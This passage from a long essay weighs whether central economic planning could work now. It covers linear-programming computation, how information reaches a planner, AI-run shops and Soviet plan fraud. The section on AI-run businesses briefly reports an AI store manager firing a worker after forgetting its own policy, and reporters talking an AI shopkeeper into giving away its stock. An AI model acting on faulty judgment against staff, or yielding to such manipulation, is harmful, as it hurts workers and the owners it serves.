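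*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Cosma Shalizi's 2012 essay, estimates how long this would take. The best methods he knew of, called interior-point methods, carry a guarantee that the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε),

where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of constraints and ε the error that planners will tolerate. If the variables and constraints both increase a thousandfold, the work increases by about 1,000^3.5, or 30 billion times.

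Shalizi started from Nove's figure of 12 million products. Commercial software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk doesn't help a shopper in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years.

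He considered several ways out. Planners could compute only the shadow prices and leave the rest to enterprises, but every known method made that as hard as computing the plan. They could tolerate an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million, but that only cuts the computing time to a third, which still leaves more than 300 years. They could also divide the economy into parts and solve each separately. This would save a great deal of work if the parts had nothing in common, but they all need labour.

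Planners might ignore such links and give each part its own computer. Shalizi observes that the computers would then look a lot like firms and need something like a market to coordinate them. He cites a result by Rob Axtell that people trading in pairs can approach equilibrium prices in a number of steps proportional to *n*² × log(1/ε), far fewer than any central method he knew of. The outcome depends on who trades with whom.

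The thousand-year estimate extrapolates from a worst-case guarantee, so a plan for a real economy might be much easier to compute. Shalizi saw no good reason to expect that, but in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he agreed that the difficulties were "about scale, not principle", and that the range of problems planners could handle would grow with computing power.

### Adding up a plan and choosing one

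Some readers of the essay replied that Paul Cockshott had already shown planning to be feasible. His Harmony algorithm starts with a trial output for every product, finds which products would run short or pile up, adjusts the outputs, and repeats. The steel and coal corrections in the material balance example work much the same way. In that example, each gap is a fifth of the one before, so nine rounds bring the total to within a millionth of the right answer.

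Real industries depend on each other more. If industry uses 70 percent of output to make other goods, each gap might be 70 percent of the previous one, and reaching the same accuracy would take about 39 rounds. With 12 billion combinations of product and place, and 20 inputs for each, the calculation would take roughly 9 trillion multiplications. A modern graphics processor could do them in minutes if its memory could hold the data.

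Shalizi accepts that this kind of calculation is fast, and notes that mathematicians have had similar methods since the nineteenth century. He objects that Cockshott solved a different problem, because the algorithm takes the desired outputs as given and allows only one way of making each product. In Gardner's factory, a planner who told each machine to peel equal amounts of both types could confirm that this plan balances and yields 18.3 pairs, but would never discover the plan that yields 20. Telling everyone to use the most efficient method doesn't help either, because unless one method uses less of every input, which is more efficient depends on what the inputs are worth.

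The criticism is right, but Cockshott's method would still have improved on Gosplan's balancing, which usually stopped at the direct suppliers. A working economy already has at least one method of making each product, so planners could balance the economy using those methods and then look for better ones. Cockshott's later papers include the choice among methods, although Shalizi says they don't deal with how much harder that choice makes the calculation.

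Planners could also stop at the first plan that was good enough. Shalizi found no research on whether this is easier than finding the best plan and suspected that it isn't, since one could keep raising the standard until the plan was nearly optimal. That is a good reason to doubt that a very high standard is easy to meet, but a modest standard may be enough, and the argument doesn't show that a modest one is hard to meet. In the plywood factory, the simplest plan was within 5 percent of the best.

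### Thirteen billion variables

Shalizi's estimate is based on interior-point methods. Chen, Sun and colleagues explain in *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) that these methods, like the older simplex method, depend on matrix factorizations that a computer must do largely in sequence. Both therefore make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Newer solvers use first-order methods, which rely mainly on multiplication and addition.

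The main method in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) keeps a trial plan and a trial set of shadow prices. In each round, the solver expands activities whose output is worth more than their inputs at the current prices and cuts back the others. Then it raises the price of anything the new plan uses too much of and lowers the price of anything left over. This is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do, except that the solver adjusts prices inside a computer, so factories don't have to wait for them to settle.

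Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, spread such a method across as many as 76 GPUs. Their results include these, on various combinations of hardware:

| Problem | Variables | Constraints | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shipments from factories to stores | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 32 minutes |
| Lower bound on a tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 10 minutes |
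| Worldwide liner shipping | 229 million | 15 million | 32 minutes |
| Locating heat sources, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 8 hours |
| Locating heat sources, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | Not solved |

Shalizi estimated that his version of the Soviet economy would take a thousand years to solve. The largest problem has more variables and took about half an hour, so his estimate is out of date as a forecast of how long a linear program of that size must take.

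But the shipping problem is much simpler than an economy. It has only 34 commodities, each with 20,000 factories, 20,000 warehouses and five stores, and nearly all its variables are possible shipments from a factory to a warehouse. It has exactly 60,005 constraints per commodity, which suggests that no constraint links one commodity to another. If so, it is 34 separate problems, the convenient case that Shalizi said planners would not get. A national plan would also need a balance for every product in every place, or 12 billion constraints, whereas the most in any of these solved problems is 163 million.

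Storing a plan of that size would be manageable. With 20 inputs for each product in each place, the table *C* would have 240 billion entries, about six times as many as in the largest solved problem. At the 24 bytes per entry that this solver uses, the table would fit in the memory of about 40 of the best GPUs in the study, though the solver would need more memory for working space. Allowing every product to travel between any two of the 1,000 places would add about 12 trillion variables, but planners could leave most of them out because few places make any given product. Deza and colleagues mention an earlier system, ECLIPSE, that handled a trillion variables in a web application by using the problem's special structure.

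The number of rounds the solver would need is much harder to predict. One shipping problem with 8 billion variables took 1,200 rounds, while the easy heat-source problem took 935,040 with about 1/250 as many variables. The 13.6-billion-variable run averaged about 0.4 seconds a round. At that speed, 1,200 rounds would take eight minutes and 935,040 would take four and a half days. Billions of constraints could make each round much slower, because GPUs have to exchange results whenever their parts of the problem share a constraint. In one test on Mediterranean shipping, four GPUs took slightly longer than one to do the same 4,000 rounds.

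Recent progress in theory does not settle how long it would take to compute a real plan. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) recounts how an OpenAI model solved two famous problems in linear programming in November 2026. The model found a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a power of the number of variables and constraints, however large the numbers in the data are. A polynomial bound can still be far too large to be practical, as Shalizi's power of 3.5 was in 2012. The model also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of possible plans, and the disproof means that for some problems even the shortest such route is impractically long. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports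 that a computer checked the proofs.

### Half a factory

Linear programming also assumes that planners can carry out any fraction of a project. Suppose a region can buy window panes from workshops at 2 rubles each, or build a factory for 60 million rubles that makes up to 100 million panes at 1 ruble each. If it needs 50 million panes, the workshops cost 100 million rubles and the factory 110 million, so it should use the workshops. But the linear program's solution is to build half a factory for 30 million rubles and make the panes for another 50 million, a total of 80 million, even though nobody can carry out that plan.

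Mathematicians call such a problem non-convex, because a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and a runway no matter how few people are on board. With 30 possible factories, planners have more than a billion combinations, and with 300 they have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shalizi wrote that no general-purpose method can find the best plan for such problems in a reasonable time.

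Non-convexity also weakens shadow prices. Gardner points out that Kantorovich's proof that they exist assumes machine time is perfectly divisible. If the glass factory charges 1 ruble a pane, the cost of making one more, it never earns back its 60 million. Markets have this problem too, and Shalizi notes that industries with large fixed costs tend toward monopoly.

In practice, the difficulty is often less severe. In *AI and Intro Theory*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2025) writes that modern tools can often solve or closely approximate practical versions of problems that are intractable in the worst case, including mixed-integer programs, where some variables must be whole numbers. No one yet knows whether a fast method exists for all such problems, a question known as P versus NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) says he is running out of real-world problems, apart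 from codebreaking, that would still require such a method.

But he is talking about practical problems in general, and a whole economy would be an unusually large one. Several of the GPU results also leave out the requirement that some decisions be whole numbers. The solution to the liner shipping problem ignores it, and the star calculation gives a minimum length for the tour without finding a tour.

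The steel investments that Robert Allen criticized are all-or-nothing decisions, which makes the planning problem non-convex. But a country has a limited number of steel mills, so a planner could compare a few dozen investment programs and use linear programming to work out the everyday production that each would allow. This might avoid the worst mistakes even if it missed the best combination.

### When the figures change

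The GPU times are for solving one problem with fixed figures. Soviet plans changed all year, and an AI planner would also have to cope with breakdowns and late trains.

Planners can use shadow prices to handle small changes without a new calculation. If machine 1 in Gardner's factory breaks down for half a day, the factory loses half of 6.67 pairs. But the price holds only over a limited range. Each of the first three extra days of machine 1 adds 6.67 pairs, but the fourth adds only 5, because by then machine 2 is peeling only type 2. Larger changes require a new plan. A solver can often save time by starting from the previous day's plan, and power-grid operators already re-solve their much smaller problems every few minutes. Deza and colleagues solved their largest problem from scratch, so their results don't show how much time starting from an earlier plan would save for a national plan.

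Recomputing a plan quickly cannot bring back steel that has already gone to the wrong factory. Suppose furnaces need 100 wagons of ore a week and a mine sends either 80 or 120, with equal probability. The average meets the need, so a plan based on averages holds no reserve, and in the first bad week the furnaces run 20 wagons short. A better plan would build up a stock beforehand, but to find the right amount, the planner has to work out what to do in both good and bad weeks. Ten such mines give 1,024 combinations of good and bad weeks, and forty give more than a trillion. Planners would have to work from a sample of these combinations, and eventually something outside the sample would happen.

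Kantorovich answered worries about inexact data by comparing planning to choosing eggs. If you pick the larger of two eggs, he wrote, it may turn out to be rotten, but if you pick the 500 largest from a box of 1,000, you are very unlikely to regret the choice overall. This reasoning works well for separate decisions, such as which crop to sow in each of 500 fields, but less well for a supply chain, where one bad figure for ore can stop the steel mill and then the tractor plant. Shalizi likewise warns that planning for the average case may go very badly if the errors are large.

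### A test that could settle it

A convincing test would use a model based on real supply chains, with millions of products that need the same limited labour, steel and freight, and with all-or-nothing choices about which plants to build. Researchers would measure how close a solver could get to the best plan within a day. They would then simulate a year of breakdowns and late deliveries, reporting some of them to the solver only afterwards. For comparison, they would simulate the same year using a simple rule, such as repeating last year's orders and sending more of whatever ran short.

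If the solver needed only a few thousand rounds a day and clearly beat the simple rule, a lack of computing power would no longer be a good reason to reject central planning. If it got stuck, as it did on the hard heat-source problem, Shalizi would have been right about the difficulty, though wrong about the thousand years. The hardest part of the test would be getting the data. Deza and colleagues generated their largest problems artificially, and no country keeps a record of the inputs that every product needs in every place where someone could make it.

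## Can a planner get the information without markets?

No country keeps a record of what every factory needs, but a planner could ask the factories. It could ask each one for one full report, or ask a short question, study the answers and ask again. Computer scientists have worked out how much difference the choice between these methods makes.

### One long report or many short answers

In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013), Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren set out to express Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge mathematically. In their simplest setting, each buyer wants any one item from a private list and sends messages to a centre that tries to satisfy as many buyers as possible.

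Suppose 10,000 workshops each need one machine. Each can use any of 100 general-purpose machines or one special machine that suits no other workshop, but it doesn't know which of these 101 options the other workshops want. If every workshop names one option at random, about 99 name their special machine and the other 9,901 compete for the 100 general-purpose ones. The centre can satisfy only about 199 workshops, or 2 percent. If it then announces that the general-purpose machines are taken and asks again, the remaining workshops all name their special machines, and everyone gets one.

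Dobzinski and colleagues proved that no way of wording the first message avoids this problem. With short messages and a single round, the centre's shortfall can grow roughly with the square root of the number of workshops. With more rounds, a simple auction works. Every machine starts at a price of zero. In each round, every workshop without a machine names one of its best options at the current prices. The centre then gives each named machine to one of the workshops that named it and raises its price slightly. The number of rounds needed to get close to the best result grows with the logarithm of the number of workshops, so 100 million workshops would need about twice as many rounds as 10,000.

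The longer message can still be practical, even though they call the saving in communication exponential. Suppose a million workshops each send one message, composed by a fixed rule. Their formula requires each message to contain at least 62,500 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, to guarantee half of the best result. Even complete lists from all million workshops would take about 125 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A modern planner could process such reports, though Gosplan could not have done so on paper.

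Asking each buyer for a single report is much less practical when buyers care about combinations of goods. A hundred goods can form about 10^30 combinations, and a buyer may value each one differently. Dobzinski and colleagues studied cases where two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. In these cases, repeated rounds of fairly short messages can guarantee at least half of the greatest possible total value. With only one round, and messages whose length grows less than exponentially with the number of goods, the guaranteed share shrinks roughly as fast as the fourth root of that number grows, or faster. Having 10,000 times as many goods therefore cuts the guarantee by a factor of about ten or more.

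One or two extra rounds are not enough either. Assadi (2017) proved in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* that the number of rounds must grow nearly as fast as the logarithm of the number of goods. Even when each buyer wants only one item, more rounds are needed as the number of buyers and goods grows, according to *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (2015), though the increase may be very slow.

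These results count against Gosplan, whose exchange with enterprises amounted to one and a half rounds, but not against planning in general, because a planner can hold as many rounds as it likes. Dobzinski and colleagues concede in a footnote that schemes like Lange's can essentially simulate a market and so have the same informational abilities. Their own auction would work just as well if the state owned every machine, provided the workshops answered honestly.

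Production is difficult for markets and planners alike because inputs can be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. Iron ore, for example, is worth little to a steel mill without coal. The favourable results exclude such cases. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, presents a theorem by Noam Nisan about bidders who may value combinations of goods in any way. With ten bidders, no procedure can guarantee more than a tenth of the greatest possible value unless communication grows exponentially with the number of goods. (The centre can get a tenth by giving everything to the bidder who values it most.) The theorem holds even if everyone cooperates perfectly, so it applies to AI planners as well as markets.

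Real economies are probably easier than the worst case, because needs follow patterns that a planner can learn. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a result that a single round of bids secures half of the maximum on average, if bidders' values are independent and everyone knows how likely each value is. The guarantee can fail when needs are linked, as when a drought makes every farm want the same pumps. An AI that predicts needs well might therefore skip many questions in ordinary times but have to ask them after a shock.

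### A central plan every few minutes

Electricity grids in much of the United States already combine central calculation with private information. *RTO in America*, a guide from the federal energy regulator FERC, reports that non-profit grid operators manage transmission for 190 million people. Power plant owners tell the operator what they would charge to generate in each hour of the next day. The operator's computer picks the cheapest combination that meets expected demand, then revises the plan every 5 to 15 minutes as demand changes and equipment fails.

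In FERC's example, the owner of plant A offers up to 600 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour, the owner of plant B offers up to 300 at $100, and the owner of plant C offers up to 150 at $150. If demand is 825 megawatts, the operator runs A at full power, takes the other 225 from B and pays both owners $100 per megawatt-hour. If demand is 975 megawatts, the operator also needs C, and all three owners receive $150.

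The calculation becomes harder when power lines fill up, because electricity spreads over every available path and nobody can steer it around a full line. *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2008) gives an example with three plants at the corners of a triangle. Plant A generates at $5 a unit, B at $15 and C at $16. B's owner would like to replace 900 units of its own production with power from A. But a third of the power sent from A to B flows through C, and the line from A to C can carry only 100 units. The trade therefore stops at 300 units and saves $3,000.

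B's owner can do better by also buying 300 units from C, even though C's power costs more than B's own. A third of C's power flows toward A and cancels the flow that had filled the line, so A can then send 600 units. The power from A saves $6,000 and the power from C loses $300, so the total saving rises to $5,700.

On a real grid with thousands of connection points, traders who deal in pairs have little chance of finding such combinations, because they would need to know how much everyone else was producing, and other firms keep that private. The grid operator collects all the offers at once and can solve for the best combination. It also publishes a separate price for each location, which FERC breaks down into the cost of producing the next unit, the energy lost on the way and the effect of full lines. PJM, whose grid runs from the East Coast to Illinois, lists the "shadow price" of each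 full line on its *Markets & Operations* data page. This is the same quantity that Kantorovich calculated for plywood.

In October 2004, nineteen Midwestern firms that had traded in pairs joined PJM's auction on the same day. The firms, their plants and the power lines stayed the same. Mansur and White estimate that the annual gains from trade between the regions rose from about $135 million to between $293 million and $316 million, for a one-time cost of about $40 million. *The efficiency and environmental impacts of market organization* estimates that a similar change in Texas saved about $59 million a year. Both studies attribute the gains to the central auction combining information better than traders could on their own.

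So a centre can sometimes use scattered knowledge better than decentralized trade does. But the grid operator relies on plant owners for that knowledge. Their offers reflect what they know about their boilers and what they pay for coal or gas in other markets. Private investors also decide whether to build the next plant, partly based on past auction prices, and they lose their own money if they guess wrong.

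Planners have run grids without such offers. Mansur and White note that before competition, utilities that owned both the lines and the plants solved the same mathematical problem using their own cost figures. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, compared generating costs before and after regions let markets decide which plants would run, and found that markets cut costs by 5 percent. Part of the gain came from a 25 percent increase in electricity traded between service areas, and a single national planner might have captured that part too. The old utilities' lack of market information therefore seems to have raised the cost of day-to-day operation only a little. But electricity is unusually easy to plan, because it is one standard product and meters record every unit. The utilities also bought their fuel and equipment in ordinary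 markets.

### What head offices learned about their shops

Much of what a good shopkeeper knows is the kind of local detail that Hayek thought no central planner could use. Some chains moved decisions that depend on such detail to head office decades before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies did this in the 1980s. A program at headquarters forecast the number of customers in each shop and gave staff instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra workers and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level." Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts more centralization as knowledge becomes easier to transfer.

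Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it connected its stores to headquarters in Arkansas through what was then the largest private satellite network in the country. By 1991 its software was writing each store's restocking orders and sharing sales figures with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, not in the stores, chose what each store would stock and how much.

Retailing as a whole has also become more centralized. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent recently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking such growth to heavy spending on information technology, though large chains also benefit from bulk buying and mergers.

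These companies show that a centre can learn what sells on a particular street without sending anyone there. But they also buy and sell at prices set outside the firm. Walmart can tell that its own trucks cost too much if an outside haulier quotes less. A planner that took over every haulier and supplier would still have the sales figures, but no outside prices to compare its own costs with.

### Copying skill and running shops

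AI models can also learn from examples of skilled work, while software from the 1980s could only follow rules that somebody had written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from records of past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access to it resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. New agents who used it did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

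The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little, as one would expect if the assistant mostly passed on what they already knew. The company obtained some of its best workers' tacit knowledge without asking them to put it into words, so a planner could probably do the same. But when a customer has a new problem, someone still has to find the first good answer.

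Other trials have put AI in charge of whole businesses. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, gave an agent running on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a café in Stockholm at a profit. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent advertised for staff, arranged permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, though some of that was setup costs. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to stop selling sandwiches. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more favourable about the first two weeks.

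The company's shop in San Francisco had similar trouble. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how the shop's AI manager dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports a visitor's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. At the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation and a live fish, according to *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026).

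These failures have less bearing on Hayek's argument than they seem to. An Andon Labs employee attributed the café's strange orders to the agent's limited memory, which made it lose track of what it had already bought. The café's own records contained that information, so the agent could have used it without a market. Memory is also improving. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of $9,619 and the newer GPT-6 Astra with $15,515.

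A good score in that simulation isn't strong evidence for planning, either. The designers decided in advance how the simulated customers and suppliers would behave, so the agent only has to discover what the designers already knew. The café is a better test of discovery because nobody knew beforehand what people in Stockholm would buy from it. But the agent still bought bread at market prices and could see from its bank balance that it was doing badly.

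### After the trades stop

Craig Pirrong, the economist who writes Streetwise Professor, objected in August 2026 that an AI that ran the whole economy would lose the trades it had learned from. He makes the same point about finance, where a trading program can infer from a share price what investors seem to know, but would have no price to use without a stock market.

His argument is strongest for things that change often and leave no other trace. One of his examples is how much people value free time compared with what they could buy by working more, which may vary from day to day. Sensors would still show that a machine had broken, and shops could stay open, but the planner would need substitutes for trade in machines, materials and land.

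A planner could ask people directly. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes a system that would question every factory and citizen each day and recalculate the plan each night. It might ask a dairy how much milk it needs to make one, two, and three pounds of cheese, then fit a curve to the answers. In tests on ordinary hardware, the system could plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. Samothrakis wants to use it only for basic necessities, where he expects people's needs to be fairly similar and slow to change, and he assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating.

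This would work well for facts the dairy's managers already know. But as Hayek pointed out, people may notice a saving only after prices show them where to look. If milk became scarce and its price doubled, managers might find a new way to use whey. Without that price change, a manager answering a questionnaire may honestly reply that nothing can be done.

A planner could create the scarcity deliberately by sending less milk to some dairies, and then compare the results. Such experiments need many similar workplaces. If a dairy's weekly output normally varies by about 10 percent, the planner would need roughly 1,600 dairies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 1 percent effect in one week. It could use fewer dairies if the experiment ran longer. A large country has enough dairies and bakeries for this, but it may have only three factories that make large turbines, and each may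 build a different model. Experiments are therefore least useful for specialized capital goods, which were central to Mises's argument.

The third substitute is to simulate the bids. The planner could build a model of each firm and let the models bid against one another, running millions of rounds in the time a real auction takes for one. The resulting prices would combine everything the planner knew about the firms and could reveal useful trades, just as the grid operator's calculation does. But a simulated bid can't contain anything that was missing from the model. If a mill owner has noticed that a cheaper alloy works just as well, her real bid for nickel will fall, but the simulated bid will stay the same until somebody tells the planner.

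A planner that used all three methods would recover a good part of the information that trade had provided. Pirrong is therefore wrong to suggest that an AI would have nothing to learn from once it replaced the trades. He may still be right that the substitutes would be worse, especially for new products and rare equipment. Letting state managers with real budgets bid against each other would probably recover much more, but it would also bring back a kind of market.

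### A contest that the planner won

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, uses a computer simulation to compare a planner with two markets. Each simulated economy has 150 industries and 140 firms. In the first market, firms adjust their output to expected profits, and prices rise when goods are scarce. The second adds smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. A separate program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, poor quality and corruption, so lower scores are better.

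| Measure | Planner | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 10 main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, 5 economies held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Share of essential needs unmet in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner also won in all 100 additional economies, and a program that searched for conditions under which the planner would lose found none. But Fernández Salguero argues that the design favoured the planner, so these results don't show that planning is better.

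The most obvious flaw is that 61 of the 150 industries had no firm in a typical simulated market economy, because the program assigned the 140 firms to industries at random and never let new firms enter. This helps explain why the markets left many needs unmet. The planner, by contrast, set an output for every industry. It also had a rule targeting at least 94 percent of demand for essential goods, which the scoring program rewarded, while the markets had no comparable rule. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, regardless of what the planner did.

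For the question of information, the planner's data matter most. Its estimates of demand were off by only about 3 percent on average. It also received the true table of which industries supply which, every industry's capacity, and a signal built from the local knowledge that was supposed to be hidden. The simulation therefore assumes that somebody has already solved most of the problem Hayek raised. (One simplification helped the markets instead, since their firms could produce goods without buying any inputs.)

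Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version of the simulation, in which every producer needs the same inputs under either system. Households would know their own needs and firms their own methods, while the planner would see only reports, audits and delayed totals. New firms could enter the market at a cost, and the planner would have to spend time and resources to open new factories. This would be a much better test of how each system uses existing knowledge, but still a weak test of discovery unless the simulated economy contained products and methods that its designers had not thought of.

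### Taking the prices away

Researchers could run a cheap first test with real data from the power grid. PJM publishes power plants' offers after four months. Researchers could train a model on several years of offers, then withhold all later offers, along with electricity and fuel prices. Each day the model would plan which plants should run, using weather forecasts, sensor readings and plant managers' answers to its questions. When PJM released the real offers, the researchers could calculate how much more the model's plans would have cost than the market's. If the extra cost grew quickly from month to month, Pirrong's objection would hold even in an industry that is unusually easy to plan. If it stayed small for years, running existing plants would not require a market.

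Deciding which machines to build and which new materials to try is harder, and a decisive experiment would have to include those choices. It might involve several hundred small manufacturers in separate regional groups. Half the groups, chosen at random, would keep buying machines and materials as usual. In the others, an AI would allocate these inputs without seeing any market prices for them. It could question managers, run trials and simulate bids. All the manufacturers would sell to ordinary customers, and their managers would earn the same rewards for the same results, so that researchers would not mistake the effects of different incentives for the effects of different knowledge.

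The researchers, but not the AI, would use outside market prices to compare the value of what each group sold with the cost of what it used. The experiment would have to last at least five years, long enough for old price data to become useless and for new materials and products to appear. If the planned groups kept up, including in adopting new methods, the claim that planners need trade in capital goods would be false for industries like these. If they fell further behind each year even though managers reported honestly, that would be the best evidence yet for the knowledge view. The researchers would also have to keep market prices from reaching the planned groups, because a manager might ask for less copper after reading in the newspaper that it had become expensive.

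## Do those who carry out a plan serve its purpose?

Even a planner with a sound plan and honest data depends on others to carry it out. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2004) starts from a superior who gives an order and supplies the resources for it, and a subordinate who may prefer to slack off or steal those resources. Many Soviet managers worked hard and did not steal, but they often pursued their targets in ways that defeated the targets' purpose.

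A Soviet factory director who finished the month one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, according to the American economist Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). The book drew on interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. It came out of a larger project that questioned Soviet refugees in 1950 and 1951, and Harvard Library's *The HPSSS Online* holds 707 transcripts from that project. Emigrants could describe managers' tricks in detail, but they often knew about particular cases only secondhand, and researchers could not check their stories against Soviet files until the archives opened in the 1990s.

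### Five ways to reach a target

The simplest trick was to make whatever counted most toward the plan. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan measured chandeliers in tonnes. The better-known story of a factory that fulfils its plan with one gigantic nail comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The leadership had known about the problem for decades. As Markevich and Gregory report, the government ruled in 1937 that officials should judge enterprises by finished goods of the right quality and assortment instead of by gross output. But many enterprises had no targets for secondary matters such as quality, or received them only after the plan period was over, so officials often had only gross output to judge by.

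Managers also hid what they could produce. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its 1958 crop on land it had not declared, which made its yield per hectare look high. A textile factory near Vladimir met its 1952 plan with machines that weren't in the plan. Sergei Kirov, the party leader in Leningrad, told a party congress in 1934 that managers and local party officials who were offered a target of 100 would try to get 50 and later announce that they had beaten it (quoted in Royt, 2026, *Shadow Banking and State Terror under Stalin*).

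Enterprises hoarded supplies by ordering more than they needed. According to Markevich and Gregory, the minister for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his enterprises had met their production plans for years with only 40 to 50 percent of the supplies they had requested. Some of the excess was a precaution rather than greed, since a factory that ordered only what it needed would probably run short.

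The fourth habit was the rush at the end of the month, which Russians called "storming". Moscow's aircraft factory no. 7 worked this way in the summer of 1939. The usual explanation is that factories idled early in the month and then drove their workers hard before the deadline. Harrison (2009), in an early draft of *Forging Success*, asks but does not settle whether some of the storming existed only in the factories' records. If a factory reports unfinished goods as finished on the last day of the month and completes them two weeks later, its records will show a rush even if its workers kept a steady pace.

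On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it didn't complete the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to do. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to finish within five days. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan, and it finished the work on 15 October. Between those dates, the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they hadn't earned the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the false reports.

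This was already the fifth kind of gaming, false accounts. Russians called the imaginary goods *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

### The fraud files

Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) uses two sets of formerly secret records to study add-ons between 1943 and 1962. The first comes from a brief crackdown that began in July 1946, when the government ordered the courts to get tougher on false reporting. By the next June there had been 160 trials, and the files contain summaries of 59. The second set consists of 88 cases that investigators from the Communist Party's control commission considered proven.

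The frauds were large. Where the records give a figure, the falsified amount averaged 25 percent of the plan in the court cases and 22 percent in the party cases. The average public loss in the party cases was nearly 1.7 million rubles, while the average monthly wage rose from about 570 to 1,000 rubles over the period.

The frauds also took teamwork. A buyer who needed steel would notice when it didn't arrive, so the seller had to get the buyer to keep quiet. The average party case involved five offenders, and in the largest, 76 people knew about the fraud.

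A potato scheme described in Harrison's draft shows why a buyer might agree. In 1960 the western Ukraine was supposed to send 607,000 tonnes of potatoes to the industrial east, and by November it was 147,000 tonnes short. The Ukrainian government let farms cover the gap with certificates promising delivery in spring. Farms in the Ovruch district "sold" 2,000 tonnes this way at 340 rubles a tonne. By spring the farms had used up the potatoes themselves, so under a penalty clause they bought them back at the retail price of 700 rubles. The workers in the east got none of these potatoes and the farms lost 720,000 rubles, but both the farms and the buyers had met their plans.

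In December 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. The year before, the city executive had shared out a million-ruble bonus for fulfilling a construction plan that it had illegally reduced and then failed to complete properly.

Inspectors could have an incentive to overlook defects. Royt found that management at the Kirov Plant in Leningrad paid quality inspectors more when they recorded fewer defects. The plant reported that it had fulfilled its plan by 114 percent, and its chief accountant admitted to a government investigator that the figure depended on add-ons. He spoke during Stalin's purges and had strong reason to say what the investigator wanted to hear, but the auditors also found unfinished work piling up in the plant's own accounts.

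We can't tell from Harrison's files how common fraud was. The Russian courts wrote up only a quarter of their trials, probably the more serious or complicated ones. The control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year in the late 1950s and investigated about 1,000, and its files contain only 101 complaints of plan fraud for the whole period. Emigrants usually said that small lies were everywhere and large ones rare. In the files, small lies look rare, since only 5 of the 39 cases whose size the draft reports involved less than 4 percent of the plan. The most likely explanation is that nobody in Moscow bothered with the small cases.

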